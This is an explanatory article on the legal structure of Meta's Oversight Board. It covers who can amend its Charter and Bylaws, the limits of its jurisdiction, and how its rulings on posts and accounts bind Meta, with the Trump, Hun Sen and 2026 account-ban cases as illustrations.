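# The Oversight Board's Charter and Bylaws: what binds Meta and what only advises it

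## What the Charter and Bylaws are, and who can change them

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about which posts may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust and has committed to follow its rulings to remove or restore a post, unless doing so could violate the law. Two documents define the arrangement. The Charter establishes and limits the Board's powers, and the Bylaws set out its procedures and deadlines and specify which content it may review.

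Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hinted in April 2018 at a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" for the company, as Lawfare recounts, and announced concrete plans that November. Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, published a draft charter in January 2019 and the final one that September. When Brent Harris, Facebook's director of governance, announced the final charter in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, he quoted his colleague Nick Clegg, who expected the Board to make Facebook more accountable and improve its decisions. According to Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*, an analysis from early 2020, the company also had a more self-interested motive, to show concern for its users while it was under pressure on many fronts.

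Facebook proposed the Bylaws on 28 January 2020. Harris had hoped for the first cases early that year, but the company did not name the first members until May. In June, *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020), a critique by the campaign group Accountable Tech, cited the missed deadlines and called the Board "a mere talking point". The Board began taking cases in October.

### The parties and the order of their documents

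Facebook consulted widely before finalizing the Charter, and participants often pressed for independence from the company. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, who interviewed the drafting team for *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), reports that the most common suggestion for securing it was a separate trust, endowment or foundation. Facebook chose a trust and signed the Trust Agreement with Brown Brothers Harriman, a Delaware trust company, on 16 October 2019. The next day, the trust acquired a company, Oversight Board LLC. Meta funds the trust, which funds the LLC, and the LLC pays the Board's members and employs its staff.

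Meta selects one corporate trustee and three to six individual trustees. Under the Oversight Board's Bylaws of June 2025, the individual trustees automatically also run the company that administers the Board, as its individual managers. The Board's co-chairs serve as special managers and have a say in the budget and the choice of executive director, but only the individual managers appoint Board members. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School, among the trustees. Users may ask the Board for review once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, but they have no part in appointments or amendments.

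Four documents govern the relationship among these parties, and where two conflict, the higher-ranked one controls. The Trust Agreement ranks first, followed by the agreement that governs the company (the LLC Agreement), the Charter, and the Bylaws, which include a code of conduct for members and staff. The Charter ranks third even though Klonick reports that its drafters envisioned it as a constitutional document. Under the version of the LLC Agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), the managers use the Charter and Bylaws as "guidelines" in running the company. The trustees amended that agreement in August 2023, signing once as the company's owners and again as its managers. The signature pages have no place for Meta or the Board to sign. The amendment was a small change to the wording of the purpose clause.

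For the Board's authority over posts, the Charter is still the document that counts. Article 1 of the Oversight Board's Charter of February 2023 contains a short list of powers. The Board may:

- request information that it reasonably needs from Meta;
- interpret Meta's content policies in the light of the company's stated values;
- instruct Meta to allow or remove a post;
- instruct Meta to uphold or reverse a designation, such as a finding that a post is graphic and needs a warning screen (a notice that covers a post without removing it);
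- issue written explanations of its decisions.

The Board may also give policy advice, which does not bind Meta. The Charter gives the Board "no authority or powers beyond those expressly defined by this charter", so the Board cannot infer new powers, as courts have sometimes done. New powers have to be written in, although Article 3 allows Meta, but not the Board, to add to the remedies available to the Board without amending the Charter.

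### Amending the Charter

A change to the Charter needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Any trustee or manager whose duties the change would increase must also approve it. Meta and the Board can therefore each block any change to the Board's powers under the Charter.

Klonick calls Facebook's role in the amendment process problematic. She grants that its veto has a practical purpose, since without it the Board and the trustees might adopt something that Facebook could not lawfully or technically carry out. But Facebook can also veto a feasible amendment simply because it dislikes it. Klonick adds that the amendment rule does not cover the Community Standards (Facebook's rules for posts) or the values behind them. The Board has to judge cases by both, and Meta can rewrite either on its own.

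### Amending the Bylaws

Article 5 of the Bylaws sets the rules for changing them, and the rules vary by part. The rules below are from the June 2025 version.

| Part of the Bylaws | Who may amend it | Whose consent they need |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: members, staff, case review | Two-thirds of the Board | The individual managers; also Meta for Section 3, on case review |
| Article 2: Meta's commitments, including funding, information for the Board and action on rulings | Meta, after consulting the Board and the individual managers | The individual managers; also two-thirds of the Board if the change removes an authority that the Board already has |
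| Article 3: user appeals | Meta, after consulting the Board and the individual managers | The individual managers |
| Article 4: the trust and its company | The individual managers | Meta and the corporate trustee |
| Code of conduct | The individual managers | Meta, for the parts on conflicts of interest, government officials and disqualifications |
| Everything else, including Article 5 | The individual managers, after consulting the Board and Meta | Meta, if the change removes an authority that Meta already has |

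Three general conditions also apply to amendments. No amendment may contradict the Trust Agreement, the LLC Agreement or the Charter. Any change to a trustee's or manager's duties requires that person's consent. No one may unreasonably withhold consent.

Article 2 contains most of what the Board needs from Meta, so its two-thirds rule is the Board's main protection in the Bylaws. Article 3 has no matching protection. It covers who may appeal, which kinds of content and decision they may appeal, and the deadline, which is fifteen days from Meta's final decision. Meta could cut the deadline to five days over the objection of every Board member if the individual managers agreed. It could not abolish user appeals this way, because the Charter entitles a person who posted or reported content to ask for review, but lesser restrictions are harder to rule out.

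The last row of the table shows another gap. The Board's two-thirds protection for Article 2 is in Article 5, which the individual managers can amend after only consulting the Board. Meta would have to consent if such a change took an authority away from it, but the Board has no such right. On the plain wording, the managers could delete the Board's protection, and Meta could then amend Article 2 with only the managers' consent. Trustees who agreed to this would have to reconcile it with the Trust Agreement, which, Klonick reports, makes protecting the members' independent judgment a "vital role" of the trustees.

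It is also unclear who would settle a dispute over these rules. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek noted in *Facebook's Oversight Board Bylaws* (2020) that neither the Charter nor the proposed Bylaws named anyone to interpret the Charter authoritatively or to decide whether a party was withholding its agreement in bad faith. The parties now have a duty not to withhold consent unreasonably, which gives them a standard to argue about, but Article 5 still names no one to settle disputes.

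### The 2019 statement that the Board alone could change the Bylaws

Facebook first described a much simpler rule. In September 2019 Harris wrote that the company was preparing the Bylaws on the Board's behalf, but that "ultimately the board alone will have the ability to change them". On 28 January 2020 he told reporters on a press call, transcribed in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), that the Board could amend the Bylaws "without input from Facebook".

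The text Facebook released that day contained a different rule. On Klonick's reading, two-thirds of the Board could change the provisions on its members, administration and transparency reports, while everything else needed Facebook's approval. Just Security found that Facebook only had to consult the Board before amending the sections on case-review timelines, reviewable content and appeal procedures, as long as it neither contradicted the Charter nor removed an authority already granted. The rule therefore changed between September 2019 and 28 January 2020, before the Board had any members. The members did get some say, since Harris presented the Bylaws in *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board* as a proposal that would take effect once the Board approved it.

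The Board now has less control over the Bylaws than it once did. Under the October 2022 version (Oversight Board, 2022), two-thirds of the members could amend three of the four sections of Article 1 without anyone else's consent. A general rule at the start of Article 5 also required the trustees, Facebook and a majority of the Board to agree to amendments. Read naturally, it applied to whatever the more specific rules left out, including Article 5 itself. The Oversight Board's Bylaws of February 2023 contained neither provision. They required the individual trustees' consent for any amendment by the Board or Meta, and they allowed the trustees to change the remaining provisions after consultation. The June 2025 text gives these powers to the individual managers, who are the same people as the trustees.

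Meta also gave up a power in 2023, since it could previously amend Article 3 after consultation alone. If the general rule of 2022 covered Article 5, a majority of the Board must have agreed to the rewriting. Still, the outcome is very different from what Harris described, because the Board now cannot change any article of the Bylaws by itself.

### Money, appointments and the argument about independence

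In December 2019, Facebook announced an irrevocable first grant of $130 million to the trust, enough for about six years, or two full terms of Board members. According to Klonick, the company's team had looked for a compromise between annual funding and an endowment. Annual funding would have let Facebook assess the Board each year, but the trustees would have had to keep asking for money. An endowment would have let the Board run in perpetuity, but would have left behind a permanent source of money if the Board failed.

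On the January 2020 press call, Heather Moore of the governance team said that Facebook would use two or three years of the trust's reports to start an internal conversation about an endowment. The Oversight Board's Bylaws of June 2025 don't provide for one. Meta commits to fund the trust upfront for at least six years and uses the trust's annual reports to decide on later allocations. If the Board needs more money, the individual trustees have to request it. Meta made a second contribution, of $150 million, in 2022, and reports in May 2026 described a commitment running through 2028. Irrevocability protects only money that Meta has already granted. Future funding depends on the Charter's general commitment that Meta will fund the trust, which doesn't specify an amount.

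Critics also raise concerns about the trustees' powers. The managers approve the Board's annual budget based partly on whether it complies with the Board's stated purpose, which Just Security argues leaves room for fairly open-ended judgments. Klonick notes that Facebook appoints the trustees and that the Board has no power to remove them. Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other founding members with them. Now a committee of the Board finds candidates, the whole Board votes on them, and the individual managers then have thirty days to appoint or reject each one.

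The reply to the critics rests mostly on the rules about removal. Under the Oversight Board's Charter, the trustees may remove a member early for violating the code of conduct, but not because of a content decision. Because this rule is in the Charter, Meta and the trustees cannot change it without the agreement of a majority of the Board. Several other provisions support the reply. Members' pay may not depend on the outcome of cases, and renewal is automatic for eligible members who have fulfilled their contracts and wish to stay. The LLC Agreement also bars the individual managers from interfering in the selection or decision of specific cases.

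Douek called the removal rules a "halfway house". The code of conduct she read was broad, with grounds as open as "morality", and the trustees could start a removal themselves, so a pretext would not have been hard to find. The current Bylaws require the individual managers to get the individual trustees' consent before they remove anyone, but this safeguard is weaker than it looks because the same people hold both roles.

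Just Security nonetheless thought that Facebook was unlikely to hamstring the Board, because the company had made it central to its content strategy and any attempt that became public would cause an enormous backlash. That prediction is reasonable for open interference, such as dismissing a member after an awkward ruling. It is less reassuring about a smaller grant or a shorter window for appeals, because neither would require removing a member or altering a decision, and Meta would need at most the consent of trustees it had appointed.

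## Which cases the Board can hear, and how the range has widened

People who posted or reported content can appeal to the Board against Meta's decision about it, and Meta can refer its own decisions. The Board chooses which of these cases to hear. When it began work in October 2020, users could appeal only if Meta had removed their post. They can now also appeal against Meta's decisions to leave posts up and its decisions about posts on Threads, and Meta has begun to refer bans on whole accounts.

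### User appeals and Meta referrals

Under the Oversight Board's Bylaws of June 2025, a user who wants to appeal must have an active Facebook or Instagram account, exhaust Meta's own appeals process and file within fifteen days of Meta's final decision. Meta makes the first check on eligibility and, if the content is eligible, issues the reference number the user needs to submit the case. In the appeal, the user can explain why Meta was wrong, why the Board should take the case and how Meta's decision could affect other people. A user cannot resubmit a request that the Board has rejected.

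Meta commits to refer cases that are "significant and difficult". A significant case has real-world impact and raises issues that are severe, large-scale or important for public discourse. A difficult case raises questions about Meta's policies or their enforcement, with strong arguments both for removing the content and for leaving it up. Meta finds these cases using its internal criteria. It may also refer types of content that users cannot appeal, including groups, pages, profiles, events and advertisements, which Article 3 of the Bylaws says users will be able to appeal in the future.

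The Board may decline both user appeals and Meta's referrals. Under the Oversight Board's Charter of February 2023, it should look for the cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies. A committee of members selects cases by majority vote, normally within ninety days of the appeal or referral, and the full Board can override the committee. Under the Oversight Board's Bylaws of October 2022, the Board could not decline cases that Meta referred as urgent, which went to "automatic and expedited review". The 2023 Charter lets the co-chairs refuse such referrals.

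The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), which is not legally binding, describes how cases are selected. Staff filter the appeals and referrals into a longlist, which the committee cuts to a shortlist. Meta then conducts a legal review of the shortlist and may exclude cases that the Bylaws make ineligible. The committee chooses from the rest. The Board's staff keep statistics on the cases Meta excludes.

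### What the Board cannot hear

The June 2025 Bylaws put several kinds of content and decision out of reach:

- content posted through Marketplace, fundraisers, Facebook Dating or messages, and spam;
- decisions on intellectual property reports, and decisions that Meta made to meet a legal obligation;
- anything on WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct or Oculus, Meta's virtual reality service.

This list applies unless Meta reassesses it, so only Meta can open any of these categories to review, and it does not need the Board's agreement.

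The Charter also makes a case ineligible if the Board's decision could result in criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. The Bylaws define this more narrowly. The content must be unlawful in a jurisdiction connected to it, such as the country of the person who posted or reported it, and a ruling to allow it must potentially expose Meta, its employees, or the Board's members or staff to criminal liability or adverse government action. The Bylaws also exclude content that Meta has already blocked after a valid report of illegality but did not remove for breaking the Community Standards.

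A government's dislike of a lawful post is therefore not enough to keep a case from the Board. But "could lead to" is a low threshold, and Meta decides whether a case meets it. The June 2025 text requires Meta to tell the Board promptly which criterion applies and why, which the October 2022 version did not. The rule has no procedure for the Board to contest Meta's finding.

### Posts left up, warning screens and Threads

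In January 2020, Harris wrote that cases would at first involve only individual pieces of content that Facebook had taken down. He said the company also wanted to let people challenge decisions to leave content up, and that cases about groups and pages would follow. The table compares the texts on the main changes since then. It also covers account bans, which the Board has begun to review without any matching change in the documents.

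| Subject | Bylaws of October 2022 | Bylaws of June 2025 | Charter of February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts left up | On the list of future user appeals | No longer on the future list, but not on the current list either | People who reported content may ask for review |
| Warning screens | Meta will apply them on the Board's ruling, when available | Same rule | An example of a designation the Board may uphold or reverse |
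| Threads | No mention | On the list of services open to user appeals | Covers Meta's services, "including Facebook and Instagram" |
| Account bans | Profiles on the list of future user appeals | Same rule | No mention |

In April 2021, Facebook began letting people appeal to the Board about content it had left up. The change covered posts, photos, videos, comments and shares, and Facebook introduced it in waves over several weeks (Rosen, 2021, *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram*). A person must first report the content to Facebook. If Facebook keeps it up after review, the person receives a reference number and can appeal to the Board.

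Unlike appeals against removals, this kind of appeal can involve many people who reported the same post for different reasons, so Facebook decided to let each of them appeal and to combine their reports into one case file. If the Board declines a case, other users may still appeal against the same post. This is consistent with the Bylaws' ban on resubmission if the ban applies only to a person's own earlier request.

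Rosen said the Bylaws had "originally contemplated" the change, and the Charter supports this. It lets a person who reported content ask for review, which would make little sense if users could challenge only removals. But eighteen months later, the October 2022 Bylaws still listed posts left up among future appeals. Meta has since deleted that entry, but the list of what users can appeal now, in Article 3 of the June 2025 text, still covers only content that "has been removed". Someone appealing against a post left up has to rely on the Charter and on the opening paragraph of Article 3, which also mentions people who reported content. The practice is well established, so the gap probably matters little day to day, but a reader who consulted only the list would get the scope of user appeals wrong.

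**Warning screens.** The October 2022 Bylaws commit Meta to carrying out a ruling that a post may stay up "as is, or with a warning screen (when available)". The Oversight Board later described this as an expansion of its scope that let it apply screens to posts it restored or left up. It could, for example, keep a graphic video available while requiring Meta to cover it with a warning.

The Charter provided a basis for this from the start. *6 questions about Facebook’s planned oversight body*, an article by the media trade association FIPP, quotes the 2019 text, which let the Board uphold or reverse "a designation that led to an enforcement outcome". The Bylaws made this general power usable by tying it to a specific action and a deadline. They also limited it, since Meta has to apply a screen only where one is available, and some categories of content have none.

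**Threads.** On 22 February 2024, the Board announced that it would take cases from Threads, Meta's app for short text posts (Reuters, *Meta's Oversight Board includes Threads under its purview*, 2024). Threads had 130 million users at the time. The Board said this was the first time it had extended its review to a new app. Threads users could appeal to the Board once they had exhausted Meta's own process, and Meta could also refer cases. Meta said that, because the app was still changing quickly, it could not carry out recommendations about the product for twelve months, as opposed to recommendations about its policies and their enforcement.

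The Oversight Board's Bylaws of February 2023 referred only to Facebook and Instagram. The June 2025 version adds Threads to the definition of Meta and to the services open to user appeals. The Charter needed no amendment, because its phrase "including Facebook and Instagram" allows for other services. The Bylaws also allow the Board to review content from further services if it and Meta agree.

The Charter does not cover services run by other companies, since every power in it concerns decisions by Meta. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reported that the Board had not given up on working with other companies. In October 2026 the Board published an open letter with proposals for the oversight of AI companies, which are outside its present jurisdiction.

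### The Trump suspension and the 2026 account pilot

Users have never had a right to bring account bans to the Board, but Meta has referred them. In the best-known case, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol, and referred the suspension to the Board two weeks later. In May the Board upheld the decision to restrict his accounts but objected that the penalty had no fixed length and no clear standard behind it. It gave Facebook six months to reconsider, and in June the company set the suspension at two years.

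The referral fitted the Charter more easily than a user's appeal would have, because the Charter lets Meta add questions about the treatment of content beyond whether a post should stay up. The power to add remedies also lets Meta agree to follow a ruling on an account, even though the Charter's list of powers does not mention accounts.

In late 2025, the Board announced that it would review account-level penalties in a 2026 pilot, according to Engadget. It selected the first case on 20 January. Meta said in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) that it had referred the case because of the tension it created between the values of safety, voice and dignity. Meta promised in advance to implement the Board's decision.

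The ruling came on 4 June. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which Meta had permanently disabled in 2025. Meta referred five of its posts along with the ban:

- two posts that showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist;
- a post that directed a sexual insult at the same journalist and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure;
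- a post that used an anti-gay slur against prominent politicians;
- a photograph of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, with a claim that they belonged to a religious minority and a call for their deportation.

Meta found the threats only because the journalist knew people who worked there. After her first complaint through these contacts, Meta removed the post with the sexual insult and gave the account a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties. After her second, it identified the two bullseye posts and disabled the account. The account was close to having enough strikes to be disabled automatically but did not have them yet, so Meta relied on a rule that allows a ban for a single violation if it is serious enough.

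The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It judged the bullseye images to be credible threats to shoot the journalist and an encouragement to others to do so, and found no public interest that could justify keeping them up. It also held against the account holder that Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for thirty days, without changing his behavior. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist.

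The Board was much more critical of how Meta handles bans in general. Someone without the journalist's contacts would have had no recourse, and Meta's delay also left the account holder with fewer chances to correct his behavior. Meta's pages gave conflicting thresholds for a thirty-day restriction on creating content, five strikes on one page and ten on another. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a ban was to stop the user from broadcasting live, which many users never do. The Board suggested that temporarily blocking users from posting would be more proportionate and more likely to work.

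More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, most of them from users who did not understand why Meta was disabling their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others reported that they could not appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledged that these reports were anecdotal, and people who comment on such a case are likely to have a grievance, so the comments cannot establish how often Meta bans people wrongly. They do show strong demand for an outside appeal.

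Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued no formal recommendations. It set out principles for Meta and other social media companies instead, covering:

- clear rules on when an account can be disabled;
- detailed reasons for the user, including any role played by automation or a government request;
- cooperation between companies on accounts that make credible threats of serious violence;
- appeals in which users can give written reasons, with priority for human review in borderline cases;
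- public statistics on account bans.

SMEX, a digital rights organization, read the ruling this way, arguing that it focused more on transparency, due process and appeals than on the facts of the case. But Meta's duty to respond to recommendations does not cover principles addressed to a whole industry. The Board said it expected to issue formal recommendations in later account cases.

The pilot also left the Board's power over accounts partly untested. The Bylaws define a decision as the Board's final determination "on a piece of content", which does not obviously include a ruling on an account. Meta's promise to implement the result would have covered a ruling to overturn the ban, but the Board upheld the ban, so Meta did not have to restore the account.

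### Why users still cannot appeal account bans

Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* presented the first review of account disabling under the heading "account appealability". This could mislead readers into thinking that users gained a right to appeal to the Board. In the June ruling, the Board wrote that it had received innumerable complaints from people who had lost their accounts, but that the current Charter and Bylaws did not allow it to take them as appeals. There is no sign of a Bylaw amendment since June 2025 that would change this. Meta's *Data Policy* (2026) for the appeals website, effective from April, likewise refers to appeals about content on Facebook, Instagram or Threads.

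In a case announced on 2 December 2026, Meta referred its decision about an account to the Board, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The announcement labels the case a "User Appeal", and the case number ends in "UA", but the account's owner had not even appealed to Meta. Two other users had reported the account, but the announcement does not mention an appeal by either of them. The label is therefore not evidence that the Board has begun to accept users' appeals over bans.

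The case does raise a new question, because the account had posted nothing except its profile picture. The picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement of the early twentieth century, and the account's name included a racial slur. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the same image if it had appeared in an ordinary post. It disabled the account in February 2026 because, it argued, using the image as a profile picture signaled that the account existed to support a hate organization. The Board has asked for public comments on how Meta should weigh names, pictures and other profile elements, and has not yet ruled.

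Without a case, the Board can still criticize Meta's treatment of an account, but it cannot order a remedy. On 20 October 2026, its co-chairs issued a non-binding statement about two errors during election campaigns (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta had wrongly acted against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections, and the co-chairs asked why its safeguards had not caught or quickly corrected the error. Meta had also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud policies. The co-chairs said Meta should have sent that matter to expert reviewers.

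The Board could not give users a right to appeal bans just by deciding to accept their complaints. Meta could amend Article 3 of the Bylaws, which already lists profiles among future appeals, with the individual managers' consent. It would also have to change the requirement that a person appealing have an active account, which would otherwise exclude anyone whose only account Meta had disabled. The Charter may be a greater obstacle, because it gives the right to request review to people who posted or reported content. Its clause letting Meta add remedies affects what the Board can order, not who can bring a case. A profile is arguably content itself, in which case changing the Bylaws might be enough. If the Board is right that the Charter also prevents such appeals, the Charter would have to be amended as well.

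## How a ruling on a post is made and becomes binding

After the Board selects a case, a panel of members decides it, and Meta has seven days to carry out the decision. The ruling binds Meta only on the post in the case. Meta decides whether to treat other copies of the post the same way, and it can decline any broader advice.

### A standard case from selection to publication

The ninety-day limit for selecting a case can be extended in exceptional circumstances or after a technical failure. Under the Oversight Board's Bylaws of June 2025, the Board then aims to decide a standard case within ninety days of announcing the selection. A user may therefore wait six months for a ruling even if the Board meets both the limit and the target.

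Staff assign the case to a panel of five members, chosen at random from those available and eligible. At least one must come from the region that the content primarily affects. The Bylaws recognize only seven regions, so a post about Cambodia requires someone from Asia Pacific and Oceania, who need not read Khmer or know the country's politics. Panels can make up for this by consulting outside experts, including linguists, and by requesting briefs from advocacy groups. The Board does not publish the panelists' names, for their safety.

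The panel works from a case file containing a statement from the person who appealed or posted, Meta's record of how it handled the post, and Meta's reasons, with the policy it applied. The panel can add outside research and Meta's answers to its questions. It deliberates in private. All five members must take part, and none may abstain. If one cannot attend, the panel has to reschedule or replace that member.

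Panels try to reach consensus, but a majority is enough, and the written decision then includes the dissenting views. In one case from Meta's human rights report for 2025 (Meta, 2026), only a majority of the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two posts with videos of transgender people. One video showed a woman whom someone had confronted for using a women's bathroom, and the other showed an athlete who had won a race.

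The panel's draft then goes to the whole Board, and any member may comment on it. If a majority wants the case reconsidered, a new panel conducts an expedited review. The Oversight Board's Charter requires a majority of the entire Board for this, while the Bylaws generally count only the members present. The Charter ranks higher, so its stricter rule should apply.

If a decision could reveal personal information about someone who has not consented, Meta has about three days before publication to check it for privacy problems, but it may not change the substance. The Board then publishes the decision on its website.

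### The tests a panel applies

Under the Charter, the Board determines whether Meta's decision was consistent with the company's content policies and values. The Charter also directs the Board to pay particular attention to the effect of removing content, in light of human rights norms that protect free expression.

In practice the Board uses human rights law more broadly, including as a reason to take posts down. In its 2023 ruling on the Cambodian prime minister, discussed below, it weighed the rights to vote, to physical security and to life against leaving a video up. It bases this approach on Meta's 2021 commitment to respect the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework for companies.

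Earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts, the applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar. A panel should normally follow them but does not have to. A precedent also carries less weight once Meta has rewritten the rule it concerns.

### Expedited and summary decisions

Besides its standard procedure, the Board has two shorter ones, one for emergencies and one for errors that Meta has already admitted. Decisions made under any of the three bind Meta.

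| | Standard | Expedited | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the Board uses it | Full review of a selected case | Exceptional circumstances, such as urgent real-world consequences | Meta has reversed its original decision |
| Deadline | Target of 90 days from the announced selection | 30 days at most | None in the Bylaws |
| What the panel receives | Full case file | Case file, possibly without the user's statement | Whatever it reasonably needs |
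| Review by the whole Board | Yes | No full-Board vote | No full-Board vote |

The Oversight Board's Bylaws of February 2023 contain both shorter procedures in their present form. Since then, the co-chairs have been able to refuse Meta's urgent referrals. They can also expedite a case that the Board has already selected, but only with Meta's consent. While the panel deliberates, Meta may make interim decisions about the post.

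The Board used the expedited procedure in 2023 for a Facebook video of a kidnapping during the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October. It overturned Meta's removal of the video and supported restoring it behind a warning screen, according to its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

In a 2026 summary case, a user appealed to the Board after Meta removed an educational Instagram video about the anatomy of the vulva. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta reversed its decision after the Board brought the appeal to its attention, and restored the post with a warning screen. A summary decision like this one leaves Meta with little or nothing to carry out, and mainly serves to put the error on the public record. The user benefits earlier, when the Board's inquiry makes Meta look at the post again.

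### What Meta must do within seven days

Meta must carry out a ruling within seven days of its release. Depending on the ruling, it has to allow the post, allow it with a warning screen where one is available, or remove it. It must also publish a statement on what it did and notify the people involved. Article 3 of the Bylaws, which is addressed to users, gives the deadline as "approximately" seven days, but Article 2, which contains Meta's commitment, omits "approximately".

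A ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out "could violate the law". When a ruling restores a post or leaves it up, Meta's legal department first checks whether the company is legally required to block access to the post. If so, Meta may block access "where appropriate". Meta may also block access later if it receives a valid legal notice.

The legal department may not use this check to reconsider whether the Board was right. But Meta decides whether the exception applies, and neither document gives the Board a way to challenge that finding. The exception should seldom matter, because the Board cannot hear most cases that carry this kind of legal risk.

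### Copies of the post and requests for information

A ruling can also affect copies of the post, but here Meta has much more freedom. It must look for "identical content with parallel context", meaning the same material used in the same way. If it finds any, it considers whether applying the ruling to those copies is technically and operationally feasible, and if it concludes that it is, it must act promptly. The Bylaws set no deadline in days, and neither document defines "identical" or "parallel".

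The context requirement makes sense because a politician's video threatening opponents should not necessarily be treated the same as a news report that shows the footage to expose the threat. The word "identical" limits Meta's duty more. In 2026 the Board required Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman by manipulating her likeness. The video belonged to a viral series of similar posts, but on a plain reading the duty does not extend to posts that are merely similar. The Bylaws say only that rulings will inform Meta's policies in similar contexts.

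In another case, the Board overturned Meta's decision not to label a probably manipulated audio clip in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians appeared to discuss rigging an election. Meta reports that the Board thought the company should have put a "High Risk" label on every instance of the clip. The ruling could bind Meta on the post in the case, but for the other copies the Charter only required Meta to assess whether labeling them was feasible.

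Meta also has some control over what a panel knows. For every selected case it must supply the content, basic information about the person who posted or reported it, the history of the case and the reasons for its decision. The panel can ask for more, such as figures on how many people saw the post or examples of similar content. Meta may decline if:

- it determines that the panel does not reasonably need the information;
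- providing it is not technically feasible;
- attorney-client privilege covers it;
- legal, privacy, safety or data protection concerns stand in the way.

The first ground is the most open to abuse, since it lets the company under review judge what is relevant. The Board wrote in its five-year report that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". But in the Cambodian case, Meta answered all fifteen of the Board's written questions. The Board also received the full text of a human rights assessment of Meta's work in Cambodia, which the company keeps confidential.

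### The Hun Sen case

On 9 January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, streamed a speech of an hour and 41 minutes on his Facebook page. Opponents had accused his party of stealing votes in local elections. According to the Oversight Board's *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), he told them to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat", and threatened to gather party supporters to beat them up. The page had about 14 million followers, and the video drew about 600,000 views.

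Three users reported the video. Meta's automated systems closed their reports without human review, and when the users appealed, two reviewers found no violation. On 18 January, Meta's policy experts concluded that the speech did break the rule against inciting violence, but they left the video up under the newsworthiness allowance, an exception for posts whose public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Meta argued that Cambodians had an interest in being warned about possible violence by their government, especially when local media did not report the threats. One user appealed to the Board, and Meta also referred the case.

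The Board ordered Meta to remove the video on 29 June 2023. It found that the threats were unequivocal and that leaving them up helped spread the intimidation. It also objected to Meta's use of the lack of a free press as a reason to keep the video. On that logic, a government could make its own threats more newsworthy by closing independent media.

The Board also wanted Meta to suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for at least six months. In the body of the ruling, the Board uses the language of a judgment and "holds" that Meta should suspend them. But the suspension appears in the list of recommendations, and the Board was reviewing only Meta's decision about the video. In the Trump case and the 2026 account pilot, by contrast, Meta had referred its action against the account itself. Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook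 account* said the Board had "instructed" Meta to shut down a leader's account, which overstates what the Board could do.

Meta removed the video and applied the ordinary account penalties that follow from a violation. On 28 August, it declined to suspend the accounts. Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023) gives three main reasons:

- Its protocol for restricting public figures during civil unrest was designed for crises of limited duration. Applying it to long-term state repression could lead to an indefinite suspension.
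- Conditions in Cambodia when Hun Sen made the post did not meet Meta's threshold for a crisis.
- Its normal penalty system balanced safety and expression better, in a country where Facebook was an important source of independent news.

The Board had already rejected a narrow reading of the protocol. It argued that violence can be "ongoing" during apparent calm if leaders use the threat of it to suppress dissent, and it noted that the policy did not define the term. Its reading is somewhat persuasive, since Meta wrote the protocol for public figures whom ordinary penalties might not restrain. Meta's concern about an indefinite suspension is less so, because the Board had asked for a fixed period, with a review before it ended. But the dispute was over a recommendation, so Meta's interpretation prevailed.

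Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Board, said it was "hard to imagine a clearer case" of a leader using social media to amplify threats, according to VOA Khmer's *Meta's Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as 'Failure' to Deter Violence*. VOA Khmer also reports that by then Cambodia had banned the Board's members from the country, and Hun Sen had shut down his account and handed power to his son.

### Does Meta comply, and do the rulings matter at scale?

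The Board wrote in December 2025 that Meta had kept its promise to honor rulings on whether posts stay up or come down. Meta also calls the rulings binding and publishes its response to each case. Neither source is independent, because both have an interest in showing that the arrangement works. Their claims about individual posts are still fairly convincing, because the user and anyone with the link can check whether a post is up. Compliance on copies of a post is much harder for outsiders to verify, because only Meta can search all of its services and decide which posts count as identical.

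The Bylaws require the Board's annual report to cover how quickly Meta carries out decisions. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives detailed figures on recommendations but none on how long Meta took to carry out rulings. Neither the Charter nor the Bylaws set a penalty for missing the seven-day deadline.

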